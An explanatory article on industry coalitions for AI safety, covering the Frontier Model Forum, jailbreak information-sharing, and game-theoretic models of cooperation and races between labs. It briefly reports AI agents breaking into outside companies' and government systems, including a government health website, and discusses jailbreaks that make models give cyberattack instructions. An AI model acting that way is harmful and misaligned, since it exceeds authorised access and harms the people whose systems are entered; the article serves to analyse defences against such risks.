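# Industry Coalitions for Shared AI Safety Problems

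## What an AI safety coalition is and which problems call for one

An AI safety coalition is an arrangement in which two or more competing or independent companies share information or money, set common standards, or agree to limit what they do, in order to reduce a risk from artificial intelligence. The members cooperate only on that risk and still compete for customers, researchers and computing power. The best-known example is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Other coalitions consist of a research fund, a common safety test or a signed pledge. Several formed in the second half of 2026, after AI agents had broken into the systems of outside companies and governments. The nuclear power, chemical, semiconductor and computer security industries have had similar coalitions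 for much longer, and much of what can be said about AI coalitions comes from comparing them with these.

A lab, also called a frontier developer, is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page ties "frontier" to the state of the art, as measured by standard performance benchmarks or by assessments of high-risk capabilities, so a company can stop being a frontier developer if its models don't keep up. A deployer uses AI models in its own products or operations without training the most capable ones. Examples include a hospital that summarises patient notes with a bought-in model and a bank with a customer chatbot. Either can be harmed by a weak model and have no means to fix it.

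### Regulation, contracts and open letters

Government regulation binds a company whether or not it consents. In November 2026 the Australian government announced plans for such a law. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), every frontier AI company operating in Australia would have to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation of its models and report incidents quickly, backed by a new regulator and "significant penalties". A coalition cannot compel outsiders, and it usually loses its power over members that leave. But its members can warn one another about a weakness before it has harmed anyone, while incident reports, according to a comparison by the Frontier Model Forum, go one way, typically from industry to an authority, and only after something has happened.

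In an ordinary contract, two firms trade one thing for another. For example, a lab pays an outside company to test a model and may keep the results private. In a coalition, each party adds to a shared pool and draws on what the others have added. Coalitions also use contracts to arrange this. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that in March 2025 all of the Frontier Model Forum's member firms had signed one to exchange safety information. A contract's purpose determines whether it forms a coalition, so even two labs that agreed to tell each other about dangerous flaws would form a small one.

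Signatories of an open letter state an opinion, but they don't have to contribute anything further or account to anyone afterwards. Some recent initiatives are similar. On 4 December 2026, executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended King Charles III's launch of the Dumfries House Principles for AI. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes a principle that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, and adds that the guidelines do not aim to shape a future regulatory system. The principles amount to an open letter unless the companies turn them into working rules.

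A coalition can include a government without becoming regulation. Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed at a meeting in early December to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. Officials helped set the dates, but the companies had chosen to sign.

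### One jailbreak, three companies

Business Standard's *Explained* defines a jailbreak as an attempt to make an AI model ignore its developer's safety rules. Suppose a researcher finds a way of wording requests that gets three labs' models to give instructions for a cyberattack, and reports it to one of the labs. That lab repairs its own model within days and could then warn the other two. But a warning would take up engineers' and lawyers' time, might reveal how the lab's filters work, and would make two rival products safer. Most of the benefit would go to the rivals and to people whom an attacker might otherwise have harmed. If the lab keeps quiet, it avoids these drawbacks and can still use any warnings the others send.

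The other labs can reason in the same way. Then nobody warns anybody, and each lab has to find every hole by itself while attackers use them. All three would have done better if they had routinely warned one another. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written while they were at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield call this a collective action problem, in which everyone gains if everyone cooperates, but each party believes it does better by defecting. Their definition requires only that defecting be the better choice given what each party expects of the others, whereas an older one required it to be better whatever the others do. The change matters because expectations can shift, and a lab that trusts its rivals to return the favour may find the warning worth sending.

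Free riding is a less visible form of the problem. Suppose one of the three labs accepts every warning and repairs its models, but never sends a warning of its own. It may not have broken any promise, but once the other labs notice, they will start to wonder why they should keep sending warnings.

Suppose the lab with the repair publishes it for anyone to use. The repair is then a public good, meaning that the lab cannot keep anyone from using it and one user leaves no less for the next. Firms tend to supply too little of a public good because they can benefit from it without helping to produce it. A coalition can get around this by reserving part of what it produces for its members. Economists call this members-only benefit a club good. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 lists jailbreak repositories and enhanced safety protocols among the things member firms had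 exchanged. A lab that wants the repositories has a reason to join. Whether it then has a reason to contribute depends on whether the others can see what it contributes, and the update contains no figures on contributions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, have called for public information on how much the members use the channel.

Limiting benefits to members is awkward for a safety coalition. Someone whose request one model refuses will probably try another, so, as FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out, the security of the whole field depends heavily on the weakest models an attacker can reach. A members-only repository gives firms a reason to stay but doesn't help the weakest models outside the coalition. The Forum plans to pilot voluntary exchange with non-members, beginning with other frontier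 companies, but sharing more with outsiders reduces what a firm gains by joining.

### Why AI companies share risks

The example is simplified, but the pattern is real. Labs train their models to follow instructions and also to refuse some of them, and many jailbreaks exploit the conflict between these two aims. Since the labs all train in roughly this way, a trick that works on one model often works on several. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe "universal flaws", which can affect many systems at once. They compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to notify each affected company separately, on forms that range from 7 to 53 fields. Although they credited eight of the 12 systems with some coordination across organisations, a warning sent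 to one company does not reliably reach the others.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who have both taken findings to labs, also describe a legal obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and participating researchers must sign confidentiality agreements. These agreements leave it unclear whether researchers may tell a second lab about a jailbreak that also works on its models. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of its model Claude Fable 5 explicitly permits such warnings. A lab can therefore remove this obstacle on its own, at least for flaws reported to it.

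Labs also share a reputation. Few customers or legislators can tell one company's safety work from another's, so an accident at one lab changes how people treat all of them. Australia announced its planned law on the same day it released the recommendations of a review into an incident in which OpenAI's agents got into a government health website. The incident was probably not the only reason for the law, but the law would impose the same duties on every frontier AI company in the country, including those with clean records.

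Competition adds another risk by shortening tests. Askell and colleagues describe a race in which several labs are building similar systems, and each values first place above second and second above third. If one lab cuts its safety spending to move faster, its expected place improves and everyone else's worsens, so the others have a reason to cut too. The labs end up in much the same order as if none had cut, but with riskier systems. In a bad enough race, the winner has cut safety so much that winning is barely worth it.

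This argument is theoretical, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge its main assumption, that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. In some markets latecomers do better because they can draw on the leader's research and wait for the rules to settle. Drug companies are also in as much of a hurry as anyone, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. According to the paper, the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for them. These pressures are weaker for AI companies because buyers cannot judge how safe a model is, the labs themselves have trouble measuring it, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought anything. That assessment dates from 2019. Laws such as the one Australia plans would make neglecting safety more expensive, which would reduce the need for coalitions to counter this competitive pressure.

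Some collective action problems among companies should not be solved. Firms in a price war would all earn more if none of them cut prices, but customers benefit when the firms cannot agree. Competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements. Askell and colleagues therefore distinguish cooperation on safety from an end to competition, since labs can all maintain an acceptable level of safety work and still compete in research and development.

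A problem calls for a coalition when the harm spills over to other firms or the public, and when each company holds something the others need, such as a record of attacks or a credible promise not to be the first to cut tests. A bank whose chatbot misquotes interest rates doesn't need a coalition, because the bank itself loses money and customers and will fix the chatbot on its own. If a single company outside the coalition can undo the members' work, the problem needs law as well.

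### Two ways to sort coalitions

Coalitions can be sorted by how long they are meant to last. A standing consortium, such as the Frontier Model Forum, has its own staff, its own budget and no planned end. A temporary coalition forms for one problem or one period, and its members expect it to end when that does. In the table below, the work on a common severity scale for cyber jailbreaks comes closest to a temporary coalition. Anthropic began that work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, although the Forum has since issued a framework for the same purpose. Signed pledges fit neither description because they have no staff and no end date, and they can lapse without an announcement.

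Coalitions also differ in what their members pool.

- **Information.** The Forum's agreement of 2025, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, covers weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.
- **Research money.** The AI Safety Fund made its first grants in April 2024, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page shows.
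- **Standards.** MLCommons, a consortium that publishes benchmarks, has a common test of how far a system's safety performance drops when someone tries to jailbreak it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch in late 2026 or early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.
- **Restraint.** Members hold back from something that would profit them. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, as Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes them, companies set capability thresholds and add safeguards when a model reaches one. Signatories of the Paris call of November 2026 promised to shut systems down when things go wrong, BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports.

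Restraint is the hardest of these to pool, because a member that stops holding back gains the advantage the others have given up. The strongest form of restraint would be a coordinated pause, in which labs agree to stop or slow specified AI development under stated conditions. The table contains no such agreement.

| Arrangement and start | Members | What they pool | Form | Latest confirmed status, to December 2026 |
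|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, 2016 | Technology companies, non-profits, universities | Standards | Standing | Active in mid-2025, when Longpre and colleagues consulted it |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Information, research money, standards | Standing | Running; new framework in November 2026 |
| AI Safety Fund, first grants April 2024 | Forum members and philanthropic donors | Research money | Standing | New grantees in December 2025 |
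| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Standards, restraint | Pledge | In use in February 2026 |
| AILuminate safety tests, December 2024 | MLCommons members | Standards | Standing | Jailbreak test available in October 2025 |
| Forum information-sharing agreement, March 2025 | The six Forum members | Information | Standing | Running in August 2026, per Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
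| Cyber jailbreak severity scale, mid-2026 | Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google; later the Forum | Standards | Single project | Forum version open for comment to 21 December 2026 |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Standards | Pledge | Running; first deadline 31 December 2026 |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Standards | Standing, if it starts | Planned |
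| Paris call for AI safety and security, November 2026 | Ten AI companies, six governments | Information, standards, restraint | Pledge | Running; open to new signatories |

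## When rivals gain from cooperating

A lab that delays a launch for more testing, or warns a rival about a jailbreak, takes a risk because the rival may not reciprocate. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can model this risk. In a simple model with two labs, each can cooperate, by doing an agreed amount of safety work, or defect, by skipping the work and launching sooner. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and each number is what the lab named on the left receives.

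| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Lab cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Lab defects | 5 | 1 |

If the rival cooperates, the lab gets 5 by defecting instead of 3, and if the rival defects, it gets 1 instead of 0. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither player can do better by changing only its own choice.

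The game changes if cheating a cooperative rival brings 2 instead of 5, perhaps because customers avoid a lab that they catch skipping tests. A lab that expects its rival to cooperate now does best by cooperating too (3 against 2), while one that expects defection still does best by defecting (1 against 0). The game therefore has two equilibria, a good one where both labs cooperate and a bad one where both defect. Economists call it an assurance game or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. As *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) explains in a short guide to both games, players of the stag hunt need trust and assurance to reach the good equilibrium. Trust doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because a lab gains by defecting even when it expects its rival to cooperate.

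### How much trust is enough

Askell and colleagues treat trust as the probability, t, that one lab assigns to the other cooperating. In the assurance game above, cooperating is worth 3t on average and defecting is worth 2t + (1 − t), so the lab should cooperate when t is above 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is still worth 3t, but defecting is worth 5t + (1 − t), which is higher for every value of t.

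Five factors in this framework favour cooperation. One is trust, and each of the other four corresponds to a cell of the payoff table. The right-hand columns apply them to the assurance game, changing one number at a time.

| Factor | Meaning | Change in the example | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each lab is more confident that the other will cooperate | t rises | 50%, but easier to reach |
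| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation is worth more | 3 becomes 4 | 33% |
| Low exposure | A lone cooperator loses less | 0 becomes 0.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | A lab gains less by cheating a cooperator | 2 becomes 1 | 33% |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection is worse | 1 becomes 0.5 | 33% |

In this example, cutting a lone cooperator's loss by half a point lowers the threshold as much as adding a whole point to the reward for mutual cooperation. The threshold depends on the ratio of what a lab loses by cooperating alone (1 − 0) to what it gains by cooperating when its partner does too (3 − 2). Both amounts are 1, so either change halves the ratio. A coalition that can't make cooperation more profitable may therefore still succeed by reducing what a lab loses if it cooperates alone, for instance with a format for jailbreak warnings that does not reveal how the sender's filters work.

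Trust and payoffs also affect each other. A lab that shows it trusts a rival gives the rival reason to trust it back, and a visible loss of trust spreads in the same way. Close competition makes cooperation harder because a small lead is worth more and each lab knows that the others are tempted to stop cooperating.

Askell and colleagues draw four strategies from these factors. Companies can correct false beliefs, such as the idea that security risks are safe to ignore or that rivals' interests conflict more than they do. They can work together on research they all need, such as datasets for safety research, which also lets each see what the others are investing in. They can open more of their development to scrutiny by explaining release decisions, admitting visitors or paying outsiders to find flaws. The paper recommends doing this in stages, so that neither side could gain much by cheating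 at any one stage. Finally, governments, customers and the industry itself can reward high safety standards, for example with early access to the newest computing hardware, or penalise low ones. The paper supports these strategies with the payoff table and examples but does not test them.

### Which game the labs are playing

Labs that cut corners on safety could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, since mutual defection is an equilibrium in both. If a lab is confident its rivals are complying and could cheat without being caught, but still does the safety work, it prefers cooperation, as in an assurance game. A coalition comes close to testing this when it introduces a way for members to verify one another's work but no new penalties. If members then do more safety work, they probably held back before because they weren't sure others would comply. If nothing changes until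 penalties are introduced, they were probably in a prisoner's dilemma. Good estimates of how much a lab earns by launching some months before rivals that are holding back would also help, because the two games differ in the size of that gain.

Little such evidence is public. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, writes that very few details are available even about how the Frontier Model Forum's members exchange information.

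Beliefs about danger matter as much as market data. In the first table, a lab that cheats a cooperative rival gains 5, but cheating might also cause a disaster that wipes out that gain. If the lab puts the chance of disaster above 40%, cheating is worth less on average than the 3 it would get by cooperating, and the dilemma becomes an assurance game. The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* lets readers use sliders to set their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Two labs with different estimates can be playing different games with each other, and the more worried lab then has good reason to doubt that the less worried one will reciprocate.

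The answer may also depend on the kind of cooperation. Felstead's list of what labs could do together runs from testing each other's models, which OpenAI and Anthropic tried in 2025, to pausing development when a model crosses a safety threshold. If a rival tests a lab's models carelessly, the lab has lost some staff time, but a lab that pauses alone may lose its place in the market. So the same two labs could face an assurance game over testing and a prisoner's dilemma over a pause.

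### Repeated dealings and end dates

Labs deal with one another repeatedly, so a lab that cheats today can lose its rivals' cooperation tomorrow. Whether that threat is enough to prevent cheating can be worked out by having the two labs repeat the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, every period. Both cooperate until one detects cheating, which takes k periods, and then both defect permanently. The discount factor d is the present value of one unit of payoff that arrives a period later, and it is close to 1 for a patient lab.

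A loyal lab receives 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − d) today. A cheat receives 5 for k periods and 1 in every period after that, which is worth (5(1 − d^k) + d^k)/(1 − d). Loyalty pays at least as well as cheating when

d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

For cooperation to last, a payoff that arrives when cheating is detected must be worth at least half as much to a lab as the same payoff now. This means d must be at least 0.5 if detection takes one period, about 0.79 if it takes three, and about 0.94 if it takes twelve. Anything that exposes cheating sooner, such as an outside audit, lets less patient labs sustain cooperation.

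A lab also has to discount the future for the risk that the coalition ends. If the coalition survives each period with probability p, d times p replaces d in the formula. For labs with a d of 0.95 that give the coalition a 90% chance of surviving each period, the product is 0.855, and cooperation holds even when detection takes three periods. If they give it an 80% chance, the product is 0.76, and they have to catch cheating within two periods. A coalition can therefore break up because its members doubt it will last, even when none of them has become greedier.

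Cooperation is harder to sustain when labs know which period will be the last than when the end is uncertain. In a known last period there is no later cooperation to lose, so both labs defect. Both can foresee this, so a threat to withdraw cooperation in the last period can't deter defection in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period back to the first. When the end is uncertain, there is no known last period from which this reasoning can start. If the chance of another period is always p, the average number of periods is 1/(1 − p), a formula that *Evolutionary game theory* (2023) applies to AI races of unknown length. With p at 0.8, a coalition lasts five periods on average. If its members barely discount the future, they can cooperate even with a three-period delay in detection, since the chance that the coalition lasts three more periods is 0.8 cubed, or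 0.512. If they knew it would end after exactly five periods, they would defect from the start.

A known end date can undermine cooperation in a temporary coalition, but it need not. In an assurance game, cooperation is an equilibrium even in the last period, so it does not unravel backward from there. Labs also usually have other dealings with one another after a project ends. The end of the race itself is a more serious worry. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game played once. A lab that believes it is about to pull permanently ahead is in its last period, regardless of the coalition's end date.

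Permanent punishment is also a crude threat. The punisher loses 2 in every period, and one misunderstanding can end cooperation for good. Askell and colleagues therefore see value in some forgiveness, which keeps a mistake from leading to escalating distrust.

### How many labs will join

With more than two labs, each also has to decide whether to join a coalition. Suppose there are six identical labs. A unit of safety work costs the lab that does it 10 and is worth 4 to every lab, including the one that does it. No lab would do the work alone, because it would lose 6. Each coalition member does one unit, and outsiders do none.

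| Members | Each member nets | Each outsider nets | All six labs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 | 28 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 42 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 | 56 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| 6 | 14 | – | 84 |

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce, and its approach suits labs that no one can force to cooperate. In such models, a coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A coalition needs at least three members for them to benefit. Economists first used the two stability conditions to study price-fixing cartels (*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, 2026).

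The coalition of three meets both conditions. If a member leaves, the remaining two would lose 2 each by continuing, so they stop, and the member that left gets 0 instead of 2. An outsider that joins gets 6 instead of 12, so it stays out. In a larger coalition, the others continue when one member leaves, so a member gains by leaving. In a coalition of six, for example, it gets 20 instead of 14. Voluntary membership therefore settles at three. The labs together get 42 of a possible 84, and most of the 42 goes to the labs that did nothing.

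Barrett's treaties work slightly differently, because members choose how much to do and do more as membership grows. A chapter published by FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, works through one of his examples, which has ten identical countries. Again, three sign. Each signatory nets 4,600 and each outsider 6,200, but an outsider that joined as the fourth signatory would get only 5,600. The agreement raises total benefits from 38,000 to 57,200, whereas full cooperation would bring 200,000.

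The stable coalition size of three depends on the cost and benefit formulas used, and others in the same chapter give stable coalitions of anywhere from no members to all of them. But when many countries are involved, nearly all of them sign only if there is little to gain by it. The same is true in the lab example. If each unit of safety work benefits every lab by 1.8 instead of 4, five members would still lose money and only all six would come out ahead. Every lab is then indispensable, so the coalition of six is stable, but each member nets just 0.8. FAO reports that in a repeated version of the model, full cooperation survives only up to a certain number of countries, even if the game never ends.

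A members-only benefit can make joining a coalition worthwhile. Without one, a lab that joins a working coalition puts in 10 and gets back 4 from its own unit of work, a net loss of 6. If members also get something worth at least 6 that outsiders cannot have, such as a useful enough collection of known jailbreaks, the lab at least breaks even, however many others have joined. This assumes that a member that skips the work loses the benefit.

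Real treaties are much larger than these models predict. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, reports that environmental agreements average 25 countries. He discusses what other economists have called a paradox, that such agreements are everywhere although theory suggests they should not exist or should achieve little. His own explanation is based on how long an agreement lasts. If an expected member stays away, the others sign only a short agreement and wait for that country to come back. Countries invest little in green technology under a short agreement, because those that have more of it will have to promise larger cuts in the next round. The prospect of this setback discourages countries from staying away. Harstad concludes that members should settle an agreement's length after they know who has joined, which a coalition of labs could also do. Karp and Simon (2012),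 in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that the consensus on small coalitions rests on examples with particular formulas. The safer lesson is that a lab will do its share if its departure would stop the others or if membership brings it something it can't get outside.

### Racing for a prize

Unlike the games so far, the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is a race that ends when one team builds the first very powerful AI. The other teams get nothing from their efforts. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success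 at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/µ, and winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s times e. But the team also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when s = µ/(en). If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity, and rises with µ because skill then matters more than cutting corners. The table applies the paper's formulas with µ set to 1.

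| Chance of disaster when teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Halving enmity helps in every case, which is an argument for coalitions that build trust between labs. More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, and a leader that can see a close rival behind it cuts its precautions to stay ahead. A coalition could still follow the advice of Askell and colleagues to be more open while keeping members' progress confidential, because that advice mainly concerns how labs make decisions and test their systems. In practice, openness about testing is hard to separate from openness about progress, since a test for dangerous abilities also shows how capable a model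 is. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can also get in the way of building trust.

In later models, the race runs over many rounds and players imitate each other instead of calculating their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a large population of players who tend to copy whoever is doing better. Some always follow safety precautions, some never do, and some start safely and then copy the other player's last move. Unsafe players move s times as fast as safe ones (s now stands for speed), but a player who never takes precautions loses everything with probability r. When the prize is close and large, the average payoffs depend almost entirely on r and s. A population of safe players does better than a population of unsafe ones if 1 > s(1 − r), which means r > 1 − 1/s. But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only under the stricter condition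 r > 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize.

Between the two thresholds, everyone would be better off if all players were safe, yet unsafe behaviour takes over. When unsafe players are 50% faster, this dilemma covers risks from 33% to 78%. Adding players who copy their rival's last move does not shift the thresholds, so the threat of retaliation does little to protect cooperation in a short race for a large prize. With more than two teams, the dilemma covers a wider range of risks, since a single unsafe team can win.

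Below 33%, unsafe development comes out better in the model. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone and warn that regulation there could do harm. But they measure welfare as the racers' average payoff. They also try versions in which racers share the damage from a disaster, but harm to people outside the race could justify precautions that look wasteful by this measure.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants recruited online played an AI race game in pairs. They chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. An unsafe move brought 1.5 steps of progress instead of 1 and a higher immediate payoff. It also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything, up to a maximum of 10%,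 60% or 90% depending on the group. The data did not support either of the researchers' advance predictions, that participants would play more safely at a maximum of 90% than at 60% and that attitudes to risk would predict their choices.

An unplanned analysis showed that players tended to follow their rivals. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 1.9 times as high after a rival's unsafe move. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker, because the effect was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. Players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when their shortcuts endanger others. It does suggest that many people are more cautious when their rival is, which a coalition could use if it can get its members to start safely.

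*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Above a critical market size, firms race even though building AGI has negative expected value for them. These firms would gain from a way to bind one another, and commitment devices are among the measures that improve welfare in some versions of the model.

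### Firms are not single players

The main objection to this analysis is that it treats a firm as a single player with known payoffs, when its executives, investors and engineers want different things and nobody knows what coming first in AI is worth. Askell and colleagues concede much of this. They find it implausible that companies care only about profit, and point out that employees have already shown concern about how their systems affect society. They add that companies can cooperate to different degrees, that a company can neglect safety without deciding to, and that its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept an agreement.

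They reply that they deliberately chose a bad case by assuming a company driven only by profit, since other motives will mostly push towards caution, and that treating the game as played only once also makes cooperation look harder than it is. Armstrong and colleagues list several refinements they could have made, such as uncertain capabilities and different levels of enmity between teams, but think the simple model is enough to give useful insights. Han and colleagues argue that data on the AI race are hard to get, so only models can show in advance where a policy might backfire.

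That is a reasonable defence of using models to find out what matters, but it does little to support their numbers. Some conclusions depend only on the order of the payoffs. In the repeated game, faster detection helps cooperation as long as cheating has the highest payoff and mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection. Other conclusions can reverse depending on quantities that no one has measured. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources raises the risk of catastrophe on one side of the critical market size and lowers it on the other.

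Askell and colleagues warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. A lab that expects its rivals to care only about profit will set t low and defect, which will give them a reason to defect too.

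## How a coalition is set up, and who is left out

Models of cooperation usually start with a coalition that firms can join or leave. In practice, after some event has made firms want to cooperate, someone has to bring them together. The firms then have to agree on the coalition's scope, conditions of entry, funding, voting rules and staff. The founders' early choices largely determine who can join later and what the members can do together.

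### From a scare to a working body

Many coalitions form after a scare. In August 2026 Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, was recruiting companies to an expanded Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a group that shares information about threats to essential services such as banking and energy. CNA's *JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks* quoted sources who said that cyberattacks on water systems in Minnesota and other American states had increased the need for such sharing. A scare gets executives' attention, but their interest may fade before the members have agreed on anything difficult. A coalition designed in response to one incident may also be poorly suited to dealing with a different one.

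Every member of a coalition benefits from the convener's work, so firms are tempted to leave the organising to someone else. It often falls to a large company with a lot to lose. Dimon himself contacted the heads of other banks and IT companies, and the outreach covered more than 40 firms. Smaller members may then suspect that the coalition will serve the convener first. A public authority can bring together rivals that don't trust one another, as the Monetary Authority of Singapore did with its Future of Finance Institute, which began work in November 2026. Tan reports in *MAS’ Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus* that the institute's interim chief executive also heads an office at the authority. The institute therefore has a leader from the start, but a bank may hesitate to describe its mistakes to a body run by its regulator.

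If a coalition's scope is too wide, its members may have no particular problem in common. The scope can also drift towards their commercial interests. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on adversarial distillation, in which an outsider trains its own model on the outputs of another developer's model to copy its abilities. The copy may lack the original's safeguards, so a safety body has good reason to study adversarial distillation, but stopping it also protects the members' revenue.

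A low entry threshold brings more points of view into a coalition but makes it harder for members to share secrets. NIST, the US government's standards agency, convenes a consortium with a low threshold. Its published member list includes Boeing, Baylor College of Medicine and Beck's Superior Hybrids as well as Amazon and Anthropic. Such a group can find out how a standard would affect many kinds of organisation, but a lab is unlikely to give it a working jailbreak.

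Equal membership fees are hardest on the smallest members. If fees rise with revenue, the coalition depends on its largest payer, which can threaten to leave whenever it dislikes a finding. Members can weaken that threat by committing several years of funding in advance.

The voting rule matters more as a coalition grows. Suppose each member has a 90% chance of supporting a proposal, independently of the others. A proposal that needs unanimous support passes 73% of the time with three members, 53% with six and 35% with ten. With six members and only four votes needed, it passes 98% of the time. But an outvoted firm can leave a voluntary coalition, and it is most likely to do so over an expensive proposal such as delaying a launch. Founders can also reserve seats or vetoes for themselves, and firms that join later have to accept those terms.

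Finally, a coalition has to decide who will do its work. Engineers on loan from member firms understand the models but will eventually return to their employers. Permanent staff are more independent but still rely on the members for access to models and data. If the coalition has neither, employees of member firms have to fit its projects around their regular jobs.

### The Frontier Model Forum

When the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum announced it in July 2023, they set three demanding conditions for membership. A company had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to making them safe, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's joint work. The Forum itself defines "frontier", so a newcomer needs its future rivals to agree that it is advanced and careful enough. Amazon and Meta joined ten months later. All six members are American. Nvidia and SpaceX are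 not members, although they signed the White House accord alongside four companies that are.

The Forum's three mandates are to identify good practices and support the development of standards, to advance safety research, and to help companies, governments and others share information. Its founders announced an executive director three months after the founding, and the first research grants came after eight months, but it took 20 months for all the members to sign the information-sharing agreement. That order makes sense, since a company can pay for research without revealing anything about its own weaknesses.

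The grants come from the AI Safety Fund, which the founding companies and several philanthropic donors started with a little over $10 million. In June 2025 the Forum announced further grants for work on the risks of combining AI with biology. A research fund is one of the easier things for rivals to share because each member can see what the others have paid, nobody has to disclose a secret, and the results are useful even to a firm that distrusts the rest. But researchers may be reluctant to criticise companies whose money they will need again.

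The Forum was slow to publish, issuing two briefs in its first year. One explained red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws), and the other covered measuring the computing power used in training. By the end of July 2026 it had issued 18 briefs and five longer technical reports. Several deal with capability thresholds, and others cover security for AI agents and whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning. The Forum has also sent five formal comments to US government bodies and testified before a congressional subcommittee in June 2026.

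Nearly all of this is advice. It gives labs a common vocabulary, which they need before they can compare tests or agree on a limit, but members can ignore it. No public record connects a brief to a lab's decision to delay or change a model. The founders announced plans for an advisory board and an executive board, but the Forum's *Publications* page lists no charter, dues schedule or voting rules, so an outsider cannot tell from that page whether a member could block a brief that embarrassed it.

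### A standards authority modelled on FINRA

Demis Hassabis, then running Google DeepMind, proposed a body with more power, as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (Deutscher, 2026) reported on 14 July 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, Hassabis wanted an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. He expected it to need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract skilled staff and pay for the computing power for large-scale tests.

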